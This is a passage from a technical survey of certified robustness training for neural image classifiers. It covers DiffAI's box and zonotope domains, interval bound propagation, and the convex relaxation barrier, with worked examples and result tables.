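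## Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018: training with boxes, checking with zonotopes

Training on Wong and Kolter's dual bound was slow even with random projections. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) trained on interval bounds instead, then checked the finished network with a tighter bound. Wong and Kolter had judged interval bounds too loose to be useful. Mirman et al.'s system, DiffAI, can also train on tighter bounds, so they could compare the two kinds of training directly.

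### Abstract interpretation

DiffAI takes its name and method from abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving properties of programs. An analyser runs the program once on a description of a whole set of inputs, instead of on each input separately.

The descriptions come from an abstract domain, a family of shapes such as boxes. For a description d, the concretisation γ(d) is the set of points that d stands for. An abstract transformer f# does for descriptions what a function f does for points, and it is sound if

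f(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(f#(d)).

In words, applying f to any point in the old shape gives a point in the new one. Sound transformers compose, because if g# is also sound, then g(f(γ(d))) lies inside g(γ(f#(d))), which lies inside γ(g#(f#(d))). So it is enough to write one sound transformer for each type of layer and chain them. The final shape contains the adversarial polytope.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) had used this framework to certify convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons against changes that brighten an image's lightest pixels. Its ReLU transformer handles a layer one unit at a time, cutting the shape where the unit's input is zero, transforming the two pieces separately and enclosing both results in a new shape. Singh and colleagues describe this transformer as slow and imprecise. Training also needs transformers that work with gradient descent and process a whole layer in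 parallel on a graphics card. DiffAI provides these, and automatic differentiation then computes the gradient of the bound with respect to the network's weights.

### Boxes and zonotopes

DiffAI's Box domain is interval bound propagation. A box with centre c and radius b is the set of points c + b ⊙ β, where ⊙ is entrywise multiplication and each entry of β ranges over [−1, 1].

A zonotope is the set of points c + Ee, where c is its centre, E is a matrix, and each entry of e, called an error term, ranges over [−1, 1]. Several units can depend on the same error term, which lets a zonotope represent relations between units.

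An affine layer with weights W and bias v maps the zonotope to

W(c + Ee) + v = (Wc + v) + (WE)e.

An affine layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope with the same error terms, containing exactly the points the layer can produce from the original. The image of a box is usually slanted, so the Box transformer has to enclose it in a larger box.

An example from Gehr and colleagues shows how shared error terms help. Take the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and suppose the aim is to prove that 2x₁ − x₂ is never below −2. Its true values are −1, 1, −1 and 2. The smallest box around the points is [0, 2] × [1, 3], which includes (0, 3), where the expression equals −3, so the proof fails. The points also lie in the zonotope

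x₁ = 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂, x₂ = 2 + ½e₁ + ½e₃.

Substituting gives 2x₁ − x₂ = ½e₁ + e₂ − ½e₃, which is at least −2. The proof succeeds because x₁ and x₂ share e₁, and half of its contribution cancels.

An ℓ∞ ball is both a box and a zonotope with one error term per pixel, so the two domains start from the same set and begin to differ at the first affine layer.

### Four ways through a ReLU

Zonotopes lose precision only at unstable ReLUs. Mirman and colleagues define four transformers for a unit whose input h lies between l < 0 and u > 0:

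- **zBox** discards the unit's dependence on earlier error terms and lets its output be anything from 0 to u.
- **zDiag** keeps that dependence and adds an error of up to |l|, so the output lies between h and h + |l|.
- **zSwitch** uses either zBox or zDiag for each unit, according to a rule based on volume.
- **zSmooth** takes a weighted combination of zBox and zDiag, with weights based on volume.

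Singh and colleagues later analysed a family of transformers that bound the ReLU between two parallel lines, ranging from zBox, with slope 0, to zDiag, with slope 1. In the plot of output against input, zBox covers an area of u(u − l) and zDiag an area of |l|(u − l). By area, zBox is therefore tighter when u < |l| and zDiag when u > |l|. The smallest area in the family is u|l|, at slope u/(u − l), the slope used in DeepZ. When u = |l|, this area is half that of zBox or zDiag.

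On the earlier toy network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), zBox gives y the same range as intervals, [0, 4]. With zDiag, y lies between 2x₁ and 2x₁ + 4, so its range is [−2, 6], which is wider than both the interval range and DeepZ's [−1, 3]. Keeping the relations between units can give a wider range than discarding them if the lines bounding the ReLU are badly placed.

### Error terms and the hybrid zonotope

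All four transformers add an error term for each unstable unit, and every later affine layer multiplies its weights by all the terms accumulated so far. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ball starts with 3,072 terms. If the first layer has 10,000 unstable units, a second layer of 10,000 units needs about 131 million coefficients for one image, or about half a gigabyte in single precision.

Verification time also grows with the perturbation radius, because a larger ball makes more units unstable. When Singh and colleagues ran DeepZ on a DiffAI-trained MNIST network with 34,688 hidden units, it took an average of 5 seconds per image at ε = 0.1 and 17 seconds at ε = 0.3.

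DiffAI limits this growth with the hybrid zonotope, a domain that goes back to Goubault and Putot (2008), in *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis*. Its points are

c + b ⊙ β + Ee,

the sum of a box and a zonotope. At an affine layer, E becomes WE, which loses nothing, while b becomes |W|b, as in interval propagation. At a ReLU, the new error goes into b instead of adding a column to E. The number of shared error terms then stays equal to the number of pixels at every layer. With no shared terms, the hybrid zonotope is an ordinary box.

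The hybrid versions of zBox, zSwitch and zSmooth are hBox, hSwitch and hSmooth. Later work found that hBox's loss jumps when a unit becomes unstable. Even with a fixed number of error terms, hybrid bounds take far more computation than intervals. On ConvSuper, a CIFAR-10 network with about 124,000 units, checking 2,000 test images took 0.09 seconds with Box and 40 seconds with hSwitch.

### Box training, and how the checks differ

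DiffAI's training loss has two parts:

cross-entropy at the unperturbed image + 0.1 × softplus(U).

Here U is an upper bound, over the whole ball, on how far any wrong class's logit can exceed the true class's logit. The softplus function, log(1 + eᵗ), is close to zero when t is well below zero and close to t when t is large, so the second part of the loss almost vanishes once U guarantees a comfortable margin. Wong and Kolter's loss had no separate term for accuracy on unperturbed images.

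Mirman and colleagues trained an MNIST version of ConvSuper in three ways and tested the networks at ε = 0.1:

| Training | Test error | PGD error | Verified error with hSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 2.4% | 97.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 1.2% | 1.6% | 88.8% |
| Box | 1.0% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The Box-trained network did slightly worse than the others under attack, but it was the only one that hSwitch could certify on most images. It also had the lowest test error of the three, so Box training did not reduce standard accuracy on this task.

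Checking the same network with Box gave a verified error of 11.8%, more than three times the error with hSwitch. Training had made the interval bounds tight enough to certify most images, but the tighter hSwitch check still certified many of the rest. By contrast, neither the semidefinite nor the linear-programming bound had worked well on a network trained for the other.

All these errors come from only 500 test images. The 3.6% is 18 images, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and it differs from the PGD error by only four images. Wong and colleagues reported 3.67% for their best single network on the full test set, but 500 images are too few to show which method was better.

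The PGD figures also come from a fairly weak attack of only five steps. At the same radius, Gowal and colleagues used 200 steps and ten random restarts, and fooled an ordinarily trained MNIST network on 27.72% of images. Their network had a different architecture, but the gap from 2.4% is large enough to suggest that the five-step attack missed many harmful perturbations. The small difference between 2.8% and 3.6% for the Box-trained network is more informative, because the certificates limit how many more errors a stronger attack could find.

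ε = 0.1 is an easy radius for MNIST. When Singh and colleagues applied DeepZ to the smaller DiffAI-trained network mentioned above, it certified 97 of the first 100 test images at ε = 0.1, 79 at ε = 0.2 and 37 at ε = 0.3.

### Larger networks

The clearest advantage of Box training was speed. On CIFAR-10, one pass over the data with ConvSuper took 23 seconds with ordinary training, 74 seconds with Box and 149 seconds with five-step adversarial training. A residual network with about 500,000 units took 93 seconds per pass with Box, while Wong and colleagues' largest residual network, about a fifth of the size, had taken 1,685 seconds. Mirman and colleagues took that last figure from the published paper, so the hardware may have differed, but different graphics cards are unlikely to explain an eighteenfold difference.

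Training a larger network doesn't necessarily produce more certificates. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) extended DiffAI to ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, two standard image-classification architectures with 34 and about 100 layers. In networks this deep, the bounds can grow exponentially with depth until they overflow. Their basic Box training failed on an 18-layer network, which ended with 10.2% accuracy, about as good as guessing. Training worked when they started with small boxes around random points in the ball and gradually enlarged them to fill it.

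On the full CIFAR-10 test set at ε = 8/255, ResNet-34 reached 35.1% standard accuracy and 19.5% certified accuracy, and DenseNet-100 reached 36.4% and 21.9%. These deeper networks were a notable engineering result, but a plain convolutional network with only 6,244 units did better on both measures in the same paper, reaching 43.6% and 24.7%.

The 2019 version also lets the designer choose where in the network to use a tighter bound. A correlation layer turns part of the box radius b into shared error terms, and a decorrelation layer turns shared terms back into box radius. Neither layer changes what the network computes on an ordinary image. On a 12-layer residual network, adding a few of these layers raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6% and increased the time per pass from 130 to 220 seconds. A denser arrangement reached 19.2% and took 345 seconds. With the basic training scheme,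 adding the layers lowered certified accuracy from 19.6% to 19.2%.

### Training on a tighter domain

The 2018 paper's main evidence for training on tighter bounds comes from ConvSmall, a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Training with hSmooth gave a test error of 38.0%, compared with 44.2% for Box, and the verified errors were nearly equal. But training took 36,493 seconds (about ten hours) with hSmooth and 999 seconds with Box.

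A plausible explanation is that a looser bound makes the network lose more accuracy for the same number of certificates. But the 6.2-point gap comes from a single pair of networks and is only about twice its standard error, which is about three percentage points with 500 test images if the two networks' mistakes are independent.

On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, one fully connected network failed to learn when trained with Box. Its test error was 91.4%, slightly worse than always guessing the same class. Training the same network with hSmooth reduced the test error to 15.6% but took 4,316 seconds instead of 608. Mirman and colleagues call such failures of Box training very rare and describe hSmooth as "slow but reliable". Even with hSmooth training, zSwitch could certify the network's robustness on only 21.0% of the images.

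In mid-2018, it was reasonable to conclude that interval bounds were good enough to train on, at least for small perturbations of MNIST digits, and that they made certified training practical for much larger networks than the dual bound did. There was also some evidence, though thin, that tighter bounds would produce better networks when there was enough time to train on them. But training runs on intervals might have failed as much because of the loss or the training schedule as because the intervals were loose. In October 2018, Gowal and colleagues changed both the loss and the schedule while still training on intervals, and concluded that relaxations as tight as zonotopes "are not necessary to reach tight verified bounds".

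## Gowal and colleagues, 2018: interval bounds that training makes tight

Wong and Kolter had dismissed interval bounds after testing them on a random network, and DiffAI's Box training had worked well only on easy tasks. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind kept the same bounds but changed the loss, the treatment of the last layer and the training schedule. On MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their networks had lower verified errors than any earlier single network. On most of the datasets and radii they tried, interval bounds alone certified nearly as many images as a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver.

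### The loss on worst-case logits

For each training image, IBP gives a lower and an upper bound on every logit. Gowal and colleagues build a vector of worst-case logits from the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. Certified training needs an upper bound on the loss, and cross-entropy on these logits provides it.

Bounding a margin directly gives a tighter result than bounding its two logits separately, as we saw with the toy network. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract the corresponding rows of the last weight matrix before applying interval arithmetic, a step they call "elision" of the last layer.

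The full training loss is

κ × (cross-entropy at the unperturbed image) + (1 − κ) × (cross-entropy on the worst-case logits),

where κ is a weight between 0 and 1.

DiffAI had used a softplus function in place of the second cross-entropy. Let mⱼ be the lower bound on the margin over class j. Cross-entropy on the worst-case logits equals log(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ)), while the softplus loss is the sum of log(1 + e^(−mⱼ)) over j. Both are close to zero when every margin is large, but they differ when many of the bounds are far below zero, as they are early in training. The gradient of the softplus loss with respect to each of those bounds then has magnitude close to 1, so the magnitudes for nine such classes add up to about 9. For cross-entropy, the magnitudes add up to less than 1, and the class with the lowest bound accounts for most of the total.

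### Raising ε and lowering κ

Training starts as ordinary classification, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. After a short warm-up, ε rises linearly to its target while κ falls to ½ or 0. Gowal and colleagues tried both final values and kept the better result. On MNIST, the warm-up took 2,000 of 60,000 training steps and the rise in ε took the next 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the rise took half of the 100,000 steps.

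The slow rise is essential. When Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.4 without it, the best accuracy was 11.35%. That is exactly the share of ones among the test digits, so the networks had probably learned to give the same answer to every image.

The initial looseness of the bounds is a likely explanation. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, illustrate it with a square that each layer rotates by 45 degrees. IBP must enclose the tilted square in an upright one with sides √2 times as long, so after ten layers the box is 32 times too wide. With bounds this loose, a new network's worst-case loss is enormous. A network with all its weights at zero has a loss of only log 10, or about 2.3, at any radius, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink the weights until the output is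 constant. Starting at ε = 0 avoids this because the worst-case logits are at first the ordinary logits. The network first learns to classify, and each small increase in ε then loosens the bounds only slightly before further training tightens them again.

The schedule is also fragile. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised ε 2.5 times faster on a small MNIST network, training no longer converged. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, they kept the original schedule. The large network's test error soon fell to about 20%, but its verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 passes over the data. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. The worst had a verified error of 97.93%, although it classified almost half of the unperturbed images correctly. Gowal and colleagues got consistent results from ten runs of their large MNIST network, so the method can be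 stable with a suitable schedule.

The weight κ controls a trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues retrained the large network under three schedules and checked it with interval bounds:

| Schedule for κ | MNIST, ε = 0.3: test / verified error | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: test / verified error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 3.45% / 9.76% | 59.41% / 71.22% |
| From 1 to 0 | 2.74% / 8.73% | 58.43% / 70.81% |
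| From 1 to ½ | 2.12% / 8.47% | 49.01% / 72.68% |

On CIFAR-10, keeping half of the weight on the ordinary loss instead of lowering κ to 0 reduces the test error by more than nine percentage points and raises the verified error by less than two. On MNIST, it reduces both errors. Some later researchers dropped the κ schedule as unnecessary. But in 2026, Kaulen and colleagues searched over all the settings automatically and found that the starting and final values of κ were among the most influential in every IBP experiment. The best trade-offs often used larger values of κ than earlier work, with longer warm-ups and a slower rise in ε.

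Gowal and colleagues also trained at a larger radius than the one they tested. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, the best network was trained at 0.2, and a single network trained at 0.4 gave the best results at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the training radius was 10% above the test radius. The larger radius allows for new images, on which the margins tend to be smaller than on the training images. Zhang and colleagues found that IBP networks overfitted on MNIST at small radii when the training and test radii were equal.

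### What each change contributed

Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks of three sizes at ε = 0.4 to separate the effect of the loss from that of the last layer. All the runs used the gradual rise in ε. The figures are median verified errors over ten runs, computed with interval bounds.

| Network | Softplus | Softplus, merged last layer | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, merged last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
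| Small | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

Cross-entropy helps at every network size. Merging the last layer clearly helps the small network with softplus loss but has only a slight effect with cross-entropy. For the large network with cross-entropy, merging changes the result by 0.06 points, far less than the variation between runs, although it did make the results more consistent. A larger network can apparently learn weights that make the separate bounds tight enough.

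Network size mattered more than either change. With both changes in place, moving from the small to the large network lowers the verified error by 8.6 points. The two changes together lower it by 5.2 points on the small network and 2.0 on the large one. IBP's accuracy thus came partly from needing little computation, which made it practical to train larger networks. The published comparison covers only MNIST at this one radius, so it doesn't establish how much the changes matter on photographs.

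### Interval bounds against an exact solver

Gowal and colleagues first examined tightness on a toy problem resembling Wong and Kolter's, using a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units. They densely sampled the ball around one training point to draw the set of outputs, then drew the interval box around that set. The box was very loose before training, visibly tighter after 200 steps, and tighter still after 800.

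For the image classifiers, they checked each trained network with both interval bounds and the MIP procedure described earlier, which falls back on a linear program after ten minutes per image. The last column below is the number of images certified with interval bounds divided by the number certified with the MIP procedure.

| Dataset | ε | PGD error | Verified error, MIP | Verified error, IBP | IBP certificates as a share of MIP certificates |
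|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% | 99.3% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 3.90% | 4.48% | 4.53% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% | 99.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 15.01% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% | 98.5% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 32.46% | 37.60% | 39.35% | 97.2% |

At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, running a solver for up to ten minutes per image certifies only 16 more images in 10,000 than interval bounds, which take almost no computation. The gap was much larger for DiffAI's Box-trained network at ε = 0.1, where the verified error was 11.8% with intervals and 3.6% with a tighter check. Gowal and colleagues also report a large gap for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the solver certifies 590 more images than IBP.

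The table compares two methods of proof, and the MIP column isn't always the true worst-case error. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, PGD finds no adversarial example for 454 images that the solver also can't certify. For each of these images, either PGD missed an adversarial example or the solver ran out of time.

Later verifiers leave fewer such cases. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained IBP networks with better settings and checked them with a branch-and-bound verifier. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verifier certified 93.80% of images, and 94.30% withstood a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, the two figures were 55.99% and 56.10% at 2/255, and 35.28% and 35.48% at 8/255, so almost no images remained undecided. For a PGD-trained network of the same design, the same verifier certified none of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds per image. Interval training therefore makes networks much easier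 to verify exactly, as training on the dual bound did.

Zhang and colleagues, including Gowal, disclosed in 2019 that reaching 68.44% verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had required an additional adversarial loss, computed from PGD examples. Without it, the verified error was 73.52% by interval bounds and 72.91% with the solver. The gap between the two checks is still small, but interval training alone produced a noticeably weaker network than the one behind the 68.44% result.

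Interval bounds become tight only on networks trained with them, and other bounds don't become tight along with them. Zhang and colleagues took small IBP-trained networks and checked them with CROWN and with Wong and Kolter's dual bound (CAP), both usually much tighter than intervals. The results at four settings were:

| Dataset | ε | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, CROWN | Verified error, CAP |
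|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

The toy network showed how a linear relaxation can give looser bounds than intervals. If a unit's input lies between −2 and 3, CROWN's lower line z ≥ h permits an output of −2, while the interval for the output is [0, 3]. At a large radius, more units are unstable, and these errors accumulate through the layers.

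Tight bounds also do not guarantee accuracy. A network whose weights are all zero has exact interval bounds but misclassifies 90% of CIFAR-10 images. Gowal and colleagues' network for 8/255 misclassifies 50.51% of unperturbed images, compared with 16.66% after ordinary training. This gap remains with better settings. In the 2024 experiments by Mao and colleagues, IBP networks reached a standard accuracy of 67.49% at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255, while ordinary training of the same architecture gave 91.27%.

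### How training can tighten the bound: an illustration

The earlier two-input example can illustrate one way in which training tightens interval bounds. Put a weight w, between 0 and 1, on the second input:

y = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) + ReLU(x₁ − wx₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

Setting w = 1 gives the original network. For every w, the true maximum is still 2 and still lies at the corners with x₁ = 1, where both ReLUs are on and the terms in x₂ cancel.

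Interval bounds place each ReLU's input between −(1 + w) and 1 + w, so each output is at most 1 + w and the sum is at most 2 + 2w. In the triangle relaxation, the upper line on each ReLU has slope ½ and intercept (1 + w)/2. Adding the two lines gives x₁ + 1 + w, which is at most 2 + w.

| w | True maximum | Triangle bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ½ | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

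Suppose training minimises the upper bound on y. Changing w does not affect the true maximum, but the interval bound falls by 2 for each unit decrease in w, so gradient descent on the interval bound reduces w to zero. The bound is then exact, and the output no longer depends on x₂. Minimising the triangle bound also reduces w, but the gradient is half as large.

With w = 1 and x₁ = 0, the network computes |x₂|, so it can tell apart inputs that differ only in their second coordinate. Setting w = 0 tightens the bound but removes this ability. If x₂ helps with classification, the ordinary part of the loss pushes w back up.

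Whether training keeps x₂ depends on the radius. For inputs in [−ε, ε], the interval bound becomes 2ε(1 + w), so each unit of w adds 2ε to the bound. Suppose each unit of w also reduces the rest of the loss by a fixed amount a. Training on intervals then removes x₂ when a is less than 2ε and keeps it otherwise. At a small radius, more features are worth keeping, and the interval bounds stay looser. This would fit the 590-image gap on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, although an example with two inputs can only suggest an explanation for a network with 230,000 hidden units.

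Real networks show signs of the same process. Zhang and colleagues compared interval bounds during training with tighter bounds that combine intervals and CROWN. The combined bounds were far better when ε began to rise, but the difference had nearly vanished by the time ε reached its target. Morawiecki and colleagues found that the intervals in the hidden layers stayed narrow during successful IBP training, even without an explicit width term in the loss, while their widths never settled in the MNIST run that failed to converge. Adding the squared widths to the loss made training faster. After 100 passes over CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the verified error was more than 20 percentage points below that of plain IBP on the same schedule.

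Gowal and colleagues also inspected the first-layer filters of their networks. IBP training left far more weights close to zero than ordinary training did, and Wong and colleagues' method produced even sparser filters on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues concluded that IBP "strongly limits the capacity of the underlying network" and that larger networks are therefore often preferable. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) later derived the precise conditions under which interval bounds are exact and showed that these conditions severely restrict the weights.

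### Comparison with the dual bound

To compare the methods directly, Gowal and colleagues retrained networks with Wong and colleagues' method and evaluated both these networks and their own with the MIP solver. Using the same solver removes the advantage that each training method would have under its own bound.

| Dataset | ε | Dual-bound training: test / verified error | IBP training: test / verified error |
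|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.08% / 3.01% | 1.06% / 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 3.22% / 7.27% | 1.66% / 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 13.52% / 26.92% | 1.66% / 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36.01% / 49.96% | 29.84% / 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.03% / 79.21% | 50.51% / 67.96% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 18.10% / 37.96% | 14.82% / 37.60% |

IBP's advantage grows with the radius. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, it reduces the verified error by more than two-thirds and the test error by almost 90%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP remains ahead even without the extra PGD loss, with a verified error of 72.91%.

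CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is the exception. The two retrained networks differ there by only two images in 10,000, but Wong and colleagues had already published a verified error of 46.11% for their residual network, almost four points better than IBP. The retrained networks also differ in size, because the dual-bound method could not handle the largest architecture. Published results for matching architectures allow a fairer comparison:

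| Dataset and ε | Network | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, Wong and colleagues | Verified error, DiffAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 2.97% | 4.48% | 5.8% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Medium | 2.23% | 3.67% | 3.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 10.25% | 43.10% | 19.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Medium | 9.74% | 45.66% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 56.43% | 52.75% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Medium | 54.78% | 46.59% | 75.8% |
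| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 72.93% | 79.25% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Medium | 72.33% | 83.43% | – |

The IBP figures come from the MIP solver, while the other two columns rely on incomplete bounds, so the comparison favours IBP. The dual-bound networks are still ahead at 2/255, by 3.7 points for the small architecture and 8.2 for the medium one. IBP caught up with the retrained dual-bound network only with an architecture that had about five times as many hidden units.

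Gowal and colleagues report that, in their experience, the dual bound gives somewhat better feedback for training at small radii. A likely reason is that a small ball makes few units unstable, so a linear relaxation loses little precision, while interval arithmetic still loses cancellations between layers. As the radius grows, more units become unstable and the relaxation loses its advantage. IBP's weakness at small radii persisted in Kaulen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, where well-tuned IBP gave some of the best trade-offs at 8/255 but none at 2/255.

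The DiffAI column gives a rough measure of progress within Box training. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the new training procedure almost halves the verified error. The comparison is inexact because DiffAI's figures come from 500 images and a different verifier. DiffAI also measured its CIFAR-10 radii on rescaled pixels, so they only approximately match 2/255.

Adversarial training usually remained better against actual attacks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a PGD error of 3.73%, against 6.12% for the IBP network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network had the lower PGD error, 65.23% against 75.95%, but this reflects the limited architectures that Gowal and colleagues used. Under 20-step attacks, the best published adversarially trained network had an error of 52.96%, against 60.1% for the IBP network.

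### Training time and ImageNet

In the MNIST timings given earlier, a pass over the data took 3.5 seconds with IBP and about 120 seconds with Wong and colleagues' method. Gowal and colleagues used some of the time saved to train longer. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 3,200 passes on 32 of Google's tensor processing units, while Wong and colleagues had used 60 passes. A shorter run of 350 passes, with batches of 50 images instead of 1,600, reached a verified error of 71.70% at 8/255. The shorter run therefore gave most of the benefit with far less computation, but the best result required hardware that few academic groups had.

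The largest experiment was the one on reduced ImageNet photographs. Gowal and colleagues trained the same wide residual architecture in three ways and tested the networks at ε = 1/255:

| Training | Test error | PGD error | Verified error, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 51.52% | 70.03% | – |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

No one had previously certified a network on ImageNet against perturbations of this kind. The verified error of 93.87% is meaningfully better than the 99.9% from always guessing the same one of the 1,000 classes, but only 613 of the 10,000 validation images are certified. The IBP network correctly classifies fewer than a third as many unperturbed images as the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network withstood PGD on 2,997 images and the IBP network on only 912. A complete solver could have certified at most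 299 more images for the IBP network, because PGD had already found perturbations that made the network misclassify every other uncertified image it had classified correctly.

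## 2019–2021: the limit of convex relaxations, and methods that combine them with intervals

By the end of 2018, training on intervals gave lower verified errors than training on linear relaxations at all but the smallest radii. On networks not trained for certification, linear relaxations still gave much tighter bounds than intervals, and each new relaxation was a little tighter than the last. Researchers then asked how tight such relaxations could get, and whether a small amount of relaxation could improve interval training without adding much computation.

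### The best relaxation of one neuron at a time

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, put the linear methods into a single framework. It keeps the affine layers exact and replaces each activation x = σ(z) with two inequalities,

lower(z) ≤ x ≤ upper(z),

where the lower function is convex and the upper one concave. Minimising a margin under these constraints is a convex problem. The tightest choice for one neuron is the largest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it, which for an unstable ReLU gives the triangle. DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's bound all fit the framework. None of them can beat the triangle program, provided that it also computes the bounds on the hidden units.

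Salman and colleagues prove that the dual of the original problem, which keeps the exact ReLUs, has the same optimum as the dual of the relaxed problem, although it had looked as if it might give a tighter bound. The dual of the original problem splits into a separate problem for each neuron, which minimises a linear function over the neuron's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, and the hull of a ReLU's graph is the triangle. Salman and colleagues call this common limit the convex relaxation barrier.

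To find out how restrictive the limit is, Salman et al. (2019) solved the triangle program exactly, including the linear programs that bound every hidden neuron. They estimated that a network with 10,000 neurons requires about 100,000 programs for ten images, which would take roughly 11 days on one processor. Their experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

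The results below are for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact solver had an hour per image, and a range means it ran out of time on some images.

| Training | ε | PGD error | True error, from exact solver | Verified error, triangle program | Verified error, Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
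| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Dual bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the best possible single-neuron relaxation lowers the verified error by about ten points, while the exact solver lowers it by at least 37. Most of the looseness therefore comes from the triangle relaxation itself, and better linear bounds within it could not remove that looseness.

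In the last row, by contrast, the network was trained with the dual bound at ε = 0.3, and the triangle program comes within a third of a percentage point of the true error. How much the barrier matters therefore depends on the network as well as the method. However, this network misclassifies 39.22% of unperturbed digits, so it has little practical use.

Salman and colleagues also measured the largest radius that each method could certify, averaged over ten images. For a small convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training, this average was 0.0150 with Wong and Kolter's bound and 0.0189 with the full triangle program, while PGD found adversarial examples at 0.0527. Across the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. The true radius lies between the two, so these ratios may overstate how loose the relaxations are.

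They recognised that the barrier need not limit certified training, because training can produce networks on which a relaxation is accurate, and they gave interval training as an example. They still expected that "tighter estimates should lead to better results", but later training experiments often contradicted this.

### Ways past the barrier

The triangle program loses precision because it relaxes each neuron separately, as if the inputs to a layer's ReLUs filled a box. The toy network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], illustrates several ways to recover that precision. Its true maximum is 2, but the triangle program gives an upper bound of 3. Call the inputs to the two ReLUs h₁ and h₂ and their outputs z₁ and z₂.

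A verifier can relax the two neurons jointly. The triangles let h₁ and h₂ range over [−2, 2] independently, although |h₁| + |h₂| never exceeds 2. On that smaller, diamond-shaped region,

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + (h₁ + h₂)/2.

The two sides are equal at the diamond's four corners, and the left side is convex, so the inequality holds throughout the diamond. Since h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, the bound is 1 + x₁, which is at most 2. Adding the upper lines of the two triangles gives the looser bound 2 + x₁.

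Even a single neuron's relaxation can be tightened by keeping track of the neuron's separate inputs and not just their weighted sum. In the example, z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ for all allowed inputs. Adding these bounds cancels x₂ and again gives 2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a relaxation of this kind. Its fast propagation algorithm verified more than the strongest possible method within the barrier, while still treating each neuron separately.

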